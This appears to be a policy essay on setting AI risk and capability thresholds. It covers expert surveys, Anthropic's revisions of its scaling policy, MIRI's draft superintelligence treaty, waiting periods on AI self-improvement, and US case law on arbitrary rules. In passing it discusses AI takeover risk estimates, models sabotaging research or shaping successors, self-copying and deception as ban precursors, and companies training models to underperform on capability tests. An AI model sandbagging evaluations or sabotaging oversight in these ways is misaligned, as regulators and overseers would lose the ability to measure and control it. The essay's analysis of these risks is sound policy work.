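The third row shows why a company can release a capable model if it has good filters. The first row shows how hard the resulting threshold would be to test. If novices almost always fail without the model and succeed 1 percent of the time with it, 300 novices using the model would all fail about 5 percent of the time. A company would therefore need roughly 300 failures in a row to be fairly confident that the model was below the threshold. In the last row, it would need about 300,000 failures.

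The accepted risk matters more than anything else in the table, and there is little agreement about it across other industries. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in a hundred billion, depending on the industry and country. Some of those limits apply to a single installation, while people all over the world use the same AI model. A regulator could also justify a looser limit for AI if the benefits were larger, but deciding how many deaths a new medicine is worth requires a moral judgment.

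The other numbers are uncertain because companies know what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence about how many people are trying to make weapons. If the estimate of that number, N, is wrong by a factor of ten, so is the threshold. Koessler and colleagues would therefore let a company keep a capability threshold even when its risk estimates count against it, if the company had good reason to distrust those estimates. Exceeding the risk limit might require the company to tell its board or a regulator, or to run more tests, without automatically blocking a release.

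The calculation makes the value judgment visible, even if companies can overrule it. Once a company has published how much risk it will accept, it can't easily decide later that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Critics also have a figure to dispute, which the word "significantly" doesn't give them. Applying the same limit to several dangers would show whether the company was being strict about biology and lax about cyberattacks.

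### What experts thought in 2024

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts about who should make these choices. Researchers at Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI ran the survey jointly. Of 379 people invited in autumn 2024, 166 took part and 116 finished. Participants rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

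The experts most firmly rejected the statement that AI companies alone should set thresholds, which averaged −1.43. The statement that governments alone should set them averaged −0.42, and support for panels of companies, governments, academics and affected people averaged 1.08. The experts strongly agreed that outsiders should be able to verify whether a system has crossed a threshold (1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence where people set one (1.54). They also agreed that the limits of existing tests make capability thresholds hard to set and apply (1.21).

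Support for basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds was weaker, at 0.54. Participants from the private sector averaged −0.08 on this question and the others averaged 0.70, perhaps because companies would have to publish the risk they accept. Participants supported using risk thresholds to inform release decisions (1.22) but averaged zero on using them as a strict rule. These results are close to Koessler and colleagues' position, though they wrote their proposal at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which helped organize the survey, and Jonas Schuett worked on both papers.

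The survey is better evidence about how to set thresholds than about whether to have them, because respondents were not asked whether thresholds were a suitable tool. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the questions may have implied that they were. The result on companies is still hard to dismiss, and it is relevant to California's SB 53, which lets each large developer choose its own capability thresholds. That is close to the arrangement these experts liked least.

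### Companies changing their own lines

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The same two officials make the final decision on whether the company has adequately assessed a model's risks, and neither the changes nor that decision requires approval from anyone outside the company.

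The companies have often used this freedom. The Anthropic rows below are based on the policy's list of changes and a public log that Anthropic keeps.

| Date | Company | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 31, 2025 | Anthropic | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programs; split its threshold for AI research in two | To clarify which capabilities need more than ASL-3 |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Reduced four capability levels to two; stopped tracking persuasion | Clearer levels tied to action; other policies would cover persuasion |
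| May 14, 2025 | Anthropic | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop | Biological misuse was more likely to come from users bypassing filters than from theft |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Added a threshold for harmful manipulation | Misuse could change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings |
| February 24, 2026 | Anthropic | Rewrote the policy; dropped the implied promise to pause | One company pausing alone could leave less careful ones in the lead |
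| April 2, 2026 | Anthropic | Reworded its threshold for AI research | Readers had found the wording unclear |
| May 26, 2026 | Anthropic | Revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons | To match the feared scenario better |
| July 8, 2026 | Anthropic | Reworded the AI research threshold again | To settle how it applies if overall progress stays steady |

Many of these changes look like good-faith responses to new knowledge. Biologists relaxed their early rules on recombinant DNA as they learned more, and a company that noticed a badly worded threshold and left it alone would deserve more criticism than one that fixed it. But rewording the AI research threshold twice in just over three months suggests that the earlier wording did not define a very precise line.

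Two changes are harder to judge because of their timing. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in the same month that it first had to meet it. The stated reason makes sense, since an attacker who only wants advice doesn't need to steal the weights. But a company that can revise its duties just before they apply has a motive to find such reasons. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower of its two thresholds for AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required "more subjective" assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, it removed that threshold and kept a version of the higher one. Anthropic had already published a report on the model's sabotage risks, so it hadn't avoided the analysis entirely.

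The February rewrite matters most because it changed what happens if safeguards aren't ready. Anthropic had described the earlier policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The company kept its existing safeguards but now presents many of the stronger ones as recommendations for the whole industry. It cited the danger of falling behind, the ambiguous tests, a political climate hostile to regulation, and security requirements that a single company might not be able to meet.

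Williams and Freund report another reason for changing the policy. Declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold could force Anthropic into expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had a motive not to declare it. They were unhappy about losing the pause at first, but came to think that openness about the limits was better than a promise the company would not keep. They also welcomed the new reports on overall risk, though Anthropic still largely assesses itself. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treated the change as a matter of trust, since Anthropic had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous.

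Karnofsky led the rewrite. He had warned in a 2024 paper that voluntary commitments would not stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and had suggested escape clauses in case a less careful competitor got close to building a better model. Anthropic's earlier policy had such a clause in a footnote. This history fits his prediction, but it weakens the claim that people with different forecasts can agree on an if-then rule. Someone who expects the dangerous capability to appear soon trades immediate restrictions for a promise of later ones, which is a bad bargain if the company can withdraw the promise when the capability gets close.

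A statute can make such a promise harder to withdraw. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish under it. They can still move a line, but they must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance framework, so the law may not cover every promise in its better-known policy.

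## Limits on superintelligence and self-improving AI

A company with a threshold for biological weapons can at least test its current models against it. Other proposals would stop developers from building a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet. Nobody can examine such a system to decide where the line should go, so the people drawing it have to guess how AI will develop.

### "More powerful than GPT-4"

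In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI labs to pause training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The signatories wanted the labs to use the pause to write shared safety rules with outside experts, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no leading lab paused.

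The 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked labs to pause training of AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4". "Powerful" could refer to the computation used in training, to test scores, or to the harm a model could do, and a model that ranks higher on one measure may rank lower on another. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10^24 operations to train, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. That is roughly a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, yet the newer model does better on most standard tests. OpenAI also kept the amount of computation used to train GPT-4 secret, so a rival could not have checked whether its own model exceeded it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where labs needed to pause.

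This vagueness would have mattered less in a six-month pause than in a permanent law. Only a few labs were close to GPT-4 in the spring of 2023, and they knew roughly how their models compared with it. Better training methods would also have had little time to make the line obsolete. The length of the pause is harder to defend, since no one published a calculation showing why it should be six months rather than three or twelve.

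Amodei objected to the timing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he writes that a pause "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. Slowing down to study their alignment, he says, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are capable enough for researchers to learn a great deal from studying them, so extra time would now be useful.

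That is a fair point about alignment research, but people might have used the six months for other work too. Legislators could have designed audits or an incident-reporting system without a more capable model to study.

### A prohibition with conditions

The institute organized a much shorter statement in October 2025. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only with "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and clear public support. An introduction described superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Unlike the 2023 line, this one does not depend on an existing model, so it will not go out of date as models improve, but a lab cannot tell how close it is to the line.

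Dean Ball, the critic of compute thresholds, objected that nobody could turn such a statement into policy. He was willing to assume that people roughly agree on what superintelligence is, but he asked how scientists could reach a consensus that it was safe if nobody was allowed to build it. Someone would presumably have to develop it in an officially approved institution, and Ball thought giving one institution a monopoly on superintelligence might be very dangerous.

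One reply is that a public statement only has to show that people want a prohibition, and that lawyers and engineers can work out the details later. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a full draft treaty the following month. They also answer part of Ball's question about consensus. Under their plan, governments might lift the ban once alignment researchers had been solving related problems for years and agreed on which methods work. Researchers could build much of that record on weaker systems.

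However, one of their other possible conditions is a globally monitored project to develop AI with due caution, which is close to the single institution that Ball feared. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because one to ten people at a private company might end up controlling superintelligence. Whether an international body would be safer depends on who ran it, and under their draft the United States and China would run it at first.

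### Banning the result or banning the ingredients

Some proposals define the forbidden system by what it might do to people. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* discusses bans that define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as anything that could lead to human extinction. AGI usually means AI that can do whatever human minds can do. A ban that takes effect only when extinction happens can't be enforced, because nobody will be left to do it. If the ban instead covers any system that *could* cause extinction, a court has to decide whether an untested system could, and experts already disagree about that.

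Courts work with vague definitions all the time, but the essay argues that a ban on AGI cannot allow for the mistakes that result. Wrongly convicting someone of murder instead of manslaughter is terrible for the people involved, but society survives it. Companies would also exploit any vagueness in a ban, as multinationals do when they legally avoid most of a tax. A ban that companies avoided 80 percent of the time would be nearly useless.

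A ban on an AI system does not always prevent its development. The EU's AI Act, for example, bans selling or using AI systems for certain practices, such as exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but a company can still build such a system internally. The usual penalty for breaking the rules is a fine. These rules may be enough for a manipulative shopping assistant, but a superintelligent system might be dangerous before anyone sold it.

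The essay proposes banning precursors instead, which are the measurable things a developer needs or achieves on the way to the dangerous system. It cites figures from nuclear agreements, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium and 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Inspectors can weigh plutonium without predicting whether a government will ever use a bomb. For AI, the essay gives only illustrative examples, such as a system's ability to copy itself without help, acquire resources on a large scale, or systematically deceive people.

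The nuclear comparison is useful, but the essay's reading of the figures is slightly off. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses 8 kilograms as the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, and designs its inspections to detect a loss of that size. Diverting 7 kilograms to a weapon is still illegal. The Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kilograms, so even this well-known line is a debatable point within a range. There are still good physical reasons to set the line in kilograms rather than grams, because a chain reaction needs a certain mass of material, but no theory of AI gives a comparable minimum for superintelligence.

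Plutonium is also an ingredient, so it resembles training computation more than an ability to deceive. The essay argues against compute thresholds because companies could adjust their training to avoid them, and it favors tests of ability instead. But a developer can test a model only after training it. This is a strong reason to base a treaty on an ingredient if the treaty is meant to stop anyone from creating superintelligence even once, despite the known flaws of counting operations.

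### A treaty at 10^24 operations

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty defines superintelligence by outcome and also limits the inputs to AI development. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI with such superhuman cognitive performance that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Whether a system meets this definition depends partly on the world's defenses, and nobody could safely test it. But the parties would rarely have to decide whether a system qualifies, because under another clause they would assume that anyone developing AI without authorization and beyond the treaty's limits was trying to create superintelligence.

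That presumption is much harsher than the one in the EU's AI Act, because the clause gives developers no way to rebut it. In practice, the treaty's numbers would decide most cases:

| Activity | Limit | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training a new model | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Requires approval and monitoring |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
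| Keeping AI chips together outside a monitored facility | More than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025 | Prohibited |

People could keep using existing models, and the parties could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. The ban might last for decades. Scher and colleagues call many of their numbers guesses and expect further study to change them.

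MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the choice of a 10^24 FLOP threshold. Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a superintelligence. Scaling laws don't show which abilities a model with a given loss will have, and they assume that data and methods stay the same. Companies had also begun to say they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog with a cliff somewhere ahead, and argues that the driver should brake hard.

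MIRI chose a line far below the leading models of 2025, although it did not consider those models dangerous in the relevant sense. Training a model at that line would cost around a million dollars. Scher and colleagues argue that waiting until AI was closer to being dangerous would be riskier, because researchers can't reliably predict when an ability will appear. Once a dangerous model existed, governments would also have to control how people ran it, which would require more intrusive monitoring than controlling training.

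Grok 3 took about 4.6 × 10^26 operations to train and was not a superintelligence, so a model trained with the same methods and 10^24 operations would almost certainly not be one either. The line therefore leaves a safety margin of roughly a factor of 460 for better methods. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the rate MIRI cites, the margin lasts about five and a half years from Grok 3's release in February 2025. If it falls tenfold a year, the margin lasts about two years and eight months, until late 2027. MIRI expected the treaty to take a year or two to come into force, so at the faster rate much of the margin would be gone before the ban began.

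For this reason the treaty would also restrict research into better methods and limit monitored training runs to techniques on an approved list. These restrictions raise the problem of definition again, because officials can count chips but would have to judge whether a paper on training methods "materially" advanced AI toward superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea and hope to keep the ban narrow.

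The lower line also has a practical weakness. At full theoretical speed, 16 H100 chips would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations, long enough that someone might notice, but only about a week to reach the monitored threshold of 10^22. People could therefore cross that threshold on equipment the treaty lets them keep unmonitored, and MIRI concedes that inspectors probably couldn't reliably find clusters of that size.

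The argument for the 10^24 threshold is sound if missing a superintelligence would be overwhelmingly worse than giving up many harmless models. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) starts from the view that catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Someone who thinks this very unlikely has little reason to accept such a low threshold. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would forgo useful AI, impose costs on industry and create opportunities for authoritarian abuse, which makes it a demanding precaution. Their premises explain the scale of the safety margin, but 10^24 is a round number, and they could have chosen 3 × 10^24 instead.

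### A spectrum of self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement means using AI models to build better ones. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he thinks companies can build it safely. But he wants to slow development down, and his five principles for legislation include a speed limit on self-improvement.

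Amodei considers it a mistake to treat AI self-improvement as all or nothing, in a passage that *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes in full. At the mundane end, companies have for years used AI to write code that filters training data and to make calculations on their chips more efficient. At the other end, a future model might build its successor, which would build another, with no human involvement or understanding. Amodei calls this "full RSI" and says that AI cannot do it yet but may be able to soon. He asks for "a principled way to draw a line somewhere between these extremes."

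He proposes a waiting period during which companies could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later frontier models. He suggests 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend substantially. Anthropic is trying a shorter version and will not use a new frontier model for such research during the first 14 days after training.

A waiting period limits how fast AI self-improvement can repeat, but it does not separate mundane from full self-improvement. During the wait, the new model can't do even routine work on its successors' capabilities; afterwards, it can do all of that work by itself unless some other rule forbids it. A chain of models that each built the next could go through at most 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait, six with a 60-day wait, and four with a 90-day wait.

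This avoids having to decide which kinds of AI assistance are acceptable. It also makes the rule less burdensome if rapid self-improvement never happens, since new models would then speed up research only a little and a company would lose little by waiting to use them. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which proposed a similar rule in August 2026, points out that people who doubt rapid self-improvement may accept such a rule for that reason. If-then commitments have a similar appeal.

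Some evidence suggests that AI self-improvement already matters. METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026). That is a reason to have some speed limit, but it doesn't support any particular number of days.

### What supports 14, 60 or 90 days

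Amodei proposes a waiting period of "perhaps" 60 or 90 days, but the passage includes no calculation for either figure. Amodei also presents Anthropic's 14 days as an experiment. People could justify the numbers by how long it takes to test a model, or by how much total delay the wait would cause.

The time needed for testing justifies a wait of at least a week or two. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) had earlier suggested starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90, because some problems take longer to appear as models become more capable. These include problems in groups of agents, in long tasks, and in models that remember earlier work. The attack on Hugging Face lasted several days, and METR's team then spent six days at OpenAI. A test and investigation of similar length would use up most of Anthropic's 14 days, leaving little time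 to fix anything. No published test results favor 60 days over 45 or 120.

The other justification for a limit is how long it would delay dangerous abilities. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, used the group's forecasting model to estimate the delay to AI that fully automates AI research and to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's latest model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

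| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The delays are short because research continues during the wait. Gould and Bostock explain that the company keeps using its best model that has already completed the waiting period, which is only slightly less capable than the new one. The total delay to the later milestones is longer than a single wait because each new model has its own waiting period.

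For the longer period, Lifland made the generous assumptions that the rule began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement in a model. His figures are medians from wide distributions, and he calls both figures for the longer period highly uncertain. Gould and Bostock's results do not independently confirm his, because both analyses depend on the same group's modeling.

Forecasts of this kind are sensitive to their assumptions. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) uses a similar model but assumes that AI will improve slowly at judging whether an experiment's results will hold up in real use. With no waiting period, the model predicts that AI will outperform top experts in February 2029. Restoring the AI Futures Project's faster rate for that one skill moves the date to June 2027. This 20-month difference is several times as long as any delay in the table. It doesn't make the estimated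 delays wrong, but it is a reason not to use them to choose between 60 and 90 days.

### Too short for whom

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Olle Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. He objects that six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days, even if all progress halted during each wait. He compares Amodei to someone driving at 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow down to 85.

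The same calculation gives a delay of 360 to 540 days, or about 12 to 18 months, for the waiting period that Amodei wants in law. This is close to the "extra year or two" that he said in September could greatly reduce the risk. But the calculation assumes that nobody makes progress during the wait. In Gould and Bostock's model, a 60-day wait causes about a third of Häggström's 360-day delay, and they conclude that the proposal would not cause a year's delay. If the delay kept growing with the length of the wait at the rate implied by their two results, a company would have to wait about six months after each model for the delay to reach a year.

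By Amodei's own standard, 60 to 90 days looks too short to work on its own. He also proposes other measures, including outside testing and government power to block dangerous models, which might provide more time. Critics who want a longer wait have a different complaint from people who call the number arbitrary. Häggström thinks the whole range is wrong, so a good reason for choosing 14 days over 15 would hardly satisfy him.

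Häggström also objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay that. Amodei's answer cites competition, especially with authoritarian states. The Straits Times linked the gap between his recommendation and Anthropic's 14 days to pressure from investors, a few weeks after the company went public. Lifland is more positive about the experiment, calling its effect "non-negligible" if Anthropic continues it as progress speeds up, and he sees value in practicing the technique. But he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China.

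Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continued, though he suspects that figure is slightly too low. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is hard to tell from that number how serious the issues were, but it suggests that postponing training briefly can be useful even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon.

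### What counts as improving a model

Ben Lorica, a writer on data and AI, raised a more basic difficulty four weeks before Amodei's proposal. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026), he asks whether it counts as self-improvement when a coding agent improves a training pipeline, or when it runs experiments and picks the best results. Without a clear definition, he isn't sure what a ban would prohibit. He says he is cautious about new regulation and considers an AI catastrophe fairly unlikely.

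Amodei's version removes the need to define full self-improvement, but people could still dispute two of its phrases. It bars a company from using a new model with "significantly greater capabilities" to "enhance the capabilities" of later models. Suppose a new model fixes a fault in the software that feeds data to a training run. The repair might prevent a security breach and also make training faster. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work, which a regulator would struggle to separate.

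annawang's design avoids much of this problem by banning almost everything. A developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and then could use that version internally only for safety testing until the waiting period ended. The developer could keep training those weights in the meantime. An auditor can check a date and a fingerprint more easily than a researcher's purpose. The cost is over-inclusion, since the company couldn't use the new model even for its payroll software. In an emergency, such as an attack by another model, the auditor could let the company use one version early.

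The design also deals with gradual improvement. annawang would compare each version with the last model to complete its wait, so small improvements would add up until they triggered a new wait. If a rule compared each version only with the one just before it, a developer could make a hundred small improvements without any of them being significant. Someone still has to decide how large a gap makes a model "substantially" more capable.

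The AI Futures Project suggested a much longer wait, with companies using only models trained at least nine months earlier for AI research. The public would then probably get each model before the company's own researchers could use it, which would give society time to respond. The wait would also postpone the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its aims. Lorica is skeptical of proposals to require three to nine months of public use before companies use a model for AI research, because customers may never discover what it would do with access to a lab's research tools. He prefers short delays, long enough to complete safety tests.

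### Capping research and the growth of capabilities

A government could also limit how much computing power companies use to improve AI. Under one of the AI Futures Project's options, a company would have to devote at least 70 percent of its computing to outside customers and 25 percent to safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. The company would publish the code and results of its safety research, with limited exceptions, so that it would gain little from disguising other work as safety research. The AI Futures Project offers both percentages as examples and would adjust them based on measurements of AI capabilities.

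A limit on the percentage of computing a company uses for research is easier to audit than a limit based on the research's purpose, but it doesn't keep the amount of research fixed. The forecasting model that ronbodkin adapted assumes that computing power grows by about 180 percent a year. At that rate, 5 percent of a company's computing in two years would equal about 39 percent of what it has now. The AI Futures Project also worries that a constant percentage slows progress mostly while models are relatively weak, when the extra time is less valuable. A waiting period slows progress mostly when models are stronger, so the two measures work better together.

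Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27 in California's legislature on December 8, 2026. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), developers that have trained a model above 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year would face a cap on research computing and a waiting period from April 2027. The bill leaves the percentage and the number of days blank. Legislators may choose these numbers using evidence about testing and delays, or by bargaining, as they did with SB 53's revenue threshold.

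Models below 10^25 FLOP are exempt from both limits. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, but they think this exemption could defeat the bill's purpose. A new model just below the threshold may already be better at research than a larger one several months old. The waiting period would run from the last change to a model's weights. This would stop a developer from finishing the wait and then substituting an improved version, but a developer that adjusted a model in the final week to correct a safety problem would apparently have to restart the wait.

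The SAFE AI Act, the discussion draft in Congress, has a broader provision that Hashim and colleagues report would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Regulators could set such a limit without defining superintelligence or knowing where danger begins, but they would have to choose a measure of capability and a maximum rate of growth. The AI Futures Project suggests something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. Companies might train models to do badly on the tests, though the group thinks auditors could probably detect this. A general index could also rise slowly while one dangerous ability improved quickly, so the group suggests focusing on risky abilities such as automating AI research.

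A more direct rule would limit the risk itself. The AI Futures Project gives an example in which outside assessors hold each company to an average risk of about 1 percent per month of causing an irreversible AI takeover. If three companies each ran that risk independently for 18 months, the combined risk would be about 42 percent. The group knows that this is enormous compared with the limits for aircraft, but offers it as an improvement on the 75 percent it assumes for development at full speed. Risk is the right thing to limit, but a figure this high would be hard to defend to the public, and assessors would have to estimate probabilities that experts cannot agree on.

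Timing may matter more than the choice of measure. Most of the SAFE AI Act's provisions would take effect 18 months after it passed, so even if it passed in January 2027, they would not apply until July 2028. One of Lifland's colleagues has a median date of May 2027 for AI that can fully automate AI research, and the others on his team expect it later that year. If they are right, the limits on growth would take effect after the acceleration they are meant to control. On ronbodkin's slower assumptions, the government would have about seven months to use the limits before AI surpassed top experts.

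## What the law counts as arbitrary

A company can challenge a limit on AI in court as arbitrary, but judges use the word more narrowly than politicians do, to mean that the people who drew the line lacked adequate reasons for it. In the United States, how good the reasons must be depends largely on who drew the line, since courts demand very little of a legislature and much more of an agency. Lawyers also call power arbitrary when no published rule limits how officials decide each case. Anthropic faced this kind of power in June 2026, when the government cut off two of its models.

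### A line in a statute

In 1984 Congress required cable television operators to get a franchise from the local government. It exempted systems that served only commonly owned or managed buildings and stayed off public rights-of-way such as streets. Some small operators put a satellite dish on one roof and ran wires to the apartment buildings next door. These operators needed no franchise if one landlord owned all the buildings, but they did need one if the buildings belonged to two unconnected landlords, even if everything else was the same.

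A federal appeals court could think of no reason for the difference and asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to supply one. The FCC replied that it knew of none beyond those one of the judges had already offered. The court then struck down the requirement for these operators, and the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Beach Communications, Inc.* (1993), Justice Clarence Thomas suggested two reasons Congress might have had for treating commonly owned buildings differently from separately owned ones. Common ownership could be a rough sign that a system was small, so that regulating it would cost more than the regulation was worth. Or Congress might have worried that the first operator to put a dish on a block of separately owned buildings could undercut every later rival. Nobody had to show that Congress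 had considered either reason. A challenger has to rule out every conceivable reason, and legislators may rely on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data." When they have to draw a line, its exact position is "virtually unreviewable." Holmes had argued much the same in a 1928 dissent.

Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but wrote that the U.S. Supreme Court's test was "tantamount to no review at all." He was nearly right about economic regulation. The Court has struck down a few laws under this test, mostly where it suspected hostility toward a particular group. In 1973, for example, it rejected a rule that denied food stamps to households of unrelated people. Congress had apparently aimed the rule at hippies. Judges review a law much more strictly if it burdens a fundamental right, such as free speech, or classifies people by race.

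### A line drawn by an agency

Agencies have only the powers Congress gives them, and the Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious." The leading case on this standard concerned car safety. In 1977 the Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to phase in airbags or automatic seatbelts, which its safety agency estimated could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. By 1981 the companies planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent of new cars, but drivers could easily detach most of these belts permanently. The agency canceled the requirement because it decided the benefits might no longer justify a cost of about $1 billion.

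In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co.* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a federal agency had acted arbitrarily when it cancelled a rule requiring cars to have airbags or automatic seatbelts. If the belts didn't work, the obvious response was to require airbags, and the agency had not written one sentence about that option. All nine justices agreed on this point, though four thought the agency had adequately explained its doubts about the belts.

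Under the *State Farm* test, an agency has to examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made." Its decision will normally fail if any of these is true:

- it relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider
- it ignored an important aspect of the problem
- its explanation ran counter to the evidence
- its conclusion was too implausible to put down to expertise

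Judges look at the reasons an agency gave at the time, so its lawyers can't replace a bad explanation with a better one later. An agency may act on uncertain evidence, but it has to explain what evidence it has, and reciting "substantial uncertainty" does not count as an explanation.

The same test applies to adopting a rule and to repealing one, so an official who raised an AI threshold to spare more companies would need reasons too.

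An agency does not have to cover every similar case. In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed an FCC policy against owning both a newspaper and a broadcasting station in the same town. The commission had ordered owners to sell in only 16 "egregious cases", where it thought a local monopoly made diversity most urgent. The Court accepted that limit and agreed that judgments about the future public interest must rest partly on an agency's expert predictions.

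### Lead in gasoline

Two cases show how courts have applied these ideas to harm that nobody had yet proved. In the early 1970s about 90 percent of American gasoline contained lead, which improved engine performance. Scientists knew that lead was poisonous in high enough doses and that cars produced most of the lead in the air. But people also took in lead from food, and some children ate flakes of old lead paint. Nobody could tell which of these sources the lead in a person's blood had come from.

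In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to cut lead in gasoline to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon over five years, although it had concluded that it was virtually impossible to identify the exact amount of airborne lead that endangered health. The Clean Air Act let the agency control additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health, and companies challenging the rule argued that this required proof of actual harm. A three-judge panel first ruled for the companies, two to one. The majority called the rule arbitrary and capricious and demanded a factual finding that lead from cars caused a significant health hazard, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975).

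The full D.C. Circuit reheard *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976) and upheld the agency's rule by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright, who wrote the main opinion, pointed out that a hurricane can endanger a town that escapes unharmed, so a law against endangering people allows action before anyone is hurt. He also rejected the companies' fallback argument that harm had to be probable. Danger depends on both probability and severity, so a smaller chance of a worse harm can justify a rule. The break-even formula for early rules gives the same result.

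Wright accepted that deciding how much risk is too much involves policy as well as fact. The EPA could rely on theory and conflicting studies, because waiting for certainty would often permit "only reactive, not preventive, regulation," but it could not regulate on a hunch. It had published three reviews of the evidence, discussed studies on both sides, and found a "significant risk" to city children in particular. Data the judges did not have later showed that the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, as refiners used less lead.

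### Benzene in the workplace

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lost a similar case four years later. In 1978 OSHA had cut the legal limit for benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukemia at high exposures, from 10 parts per million in workplace air to 1. In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), Justice Stevens of the U.S. Supreme Court called the evidence of harm at 10 parts per million "sketchy at best."

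In the most relevant study, Dow Chemical found three leukemia deaths among 594 workers with low benzene exposure, when 0.2 would be expected by chance. But all three of those workers had probably worked with other chemicals that can cause cancer, and Dow found no leukemia deaths among workers exposed to far more benzene.

OSHA relied mainly on a general policy of assuming that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe unless someone proved otherwise, and setting the limit as low as industry could manage. It had invited comments on whether companies could achieve 1 part per million, but not on whether 10 was dangerous. It estimated that companies would have to spend about $266 million on equipment and that 35,000 workers would have lower exposures. An industry witness calculated that the change would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years.

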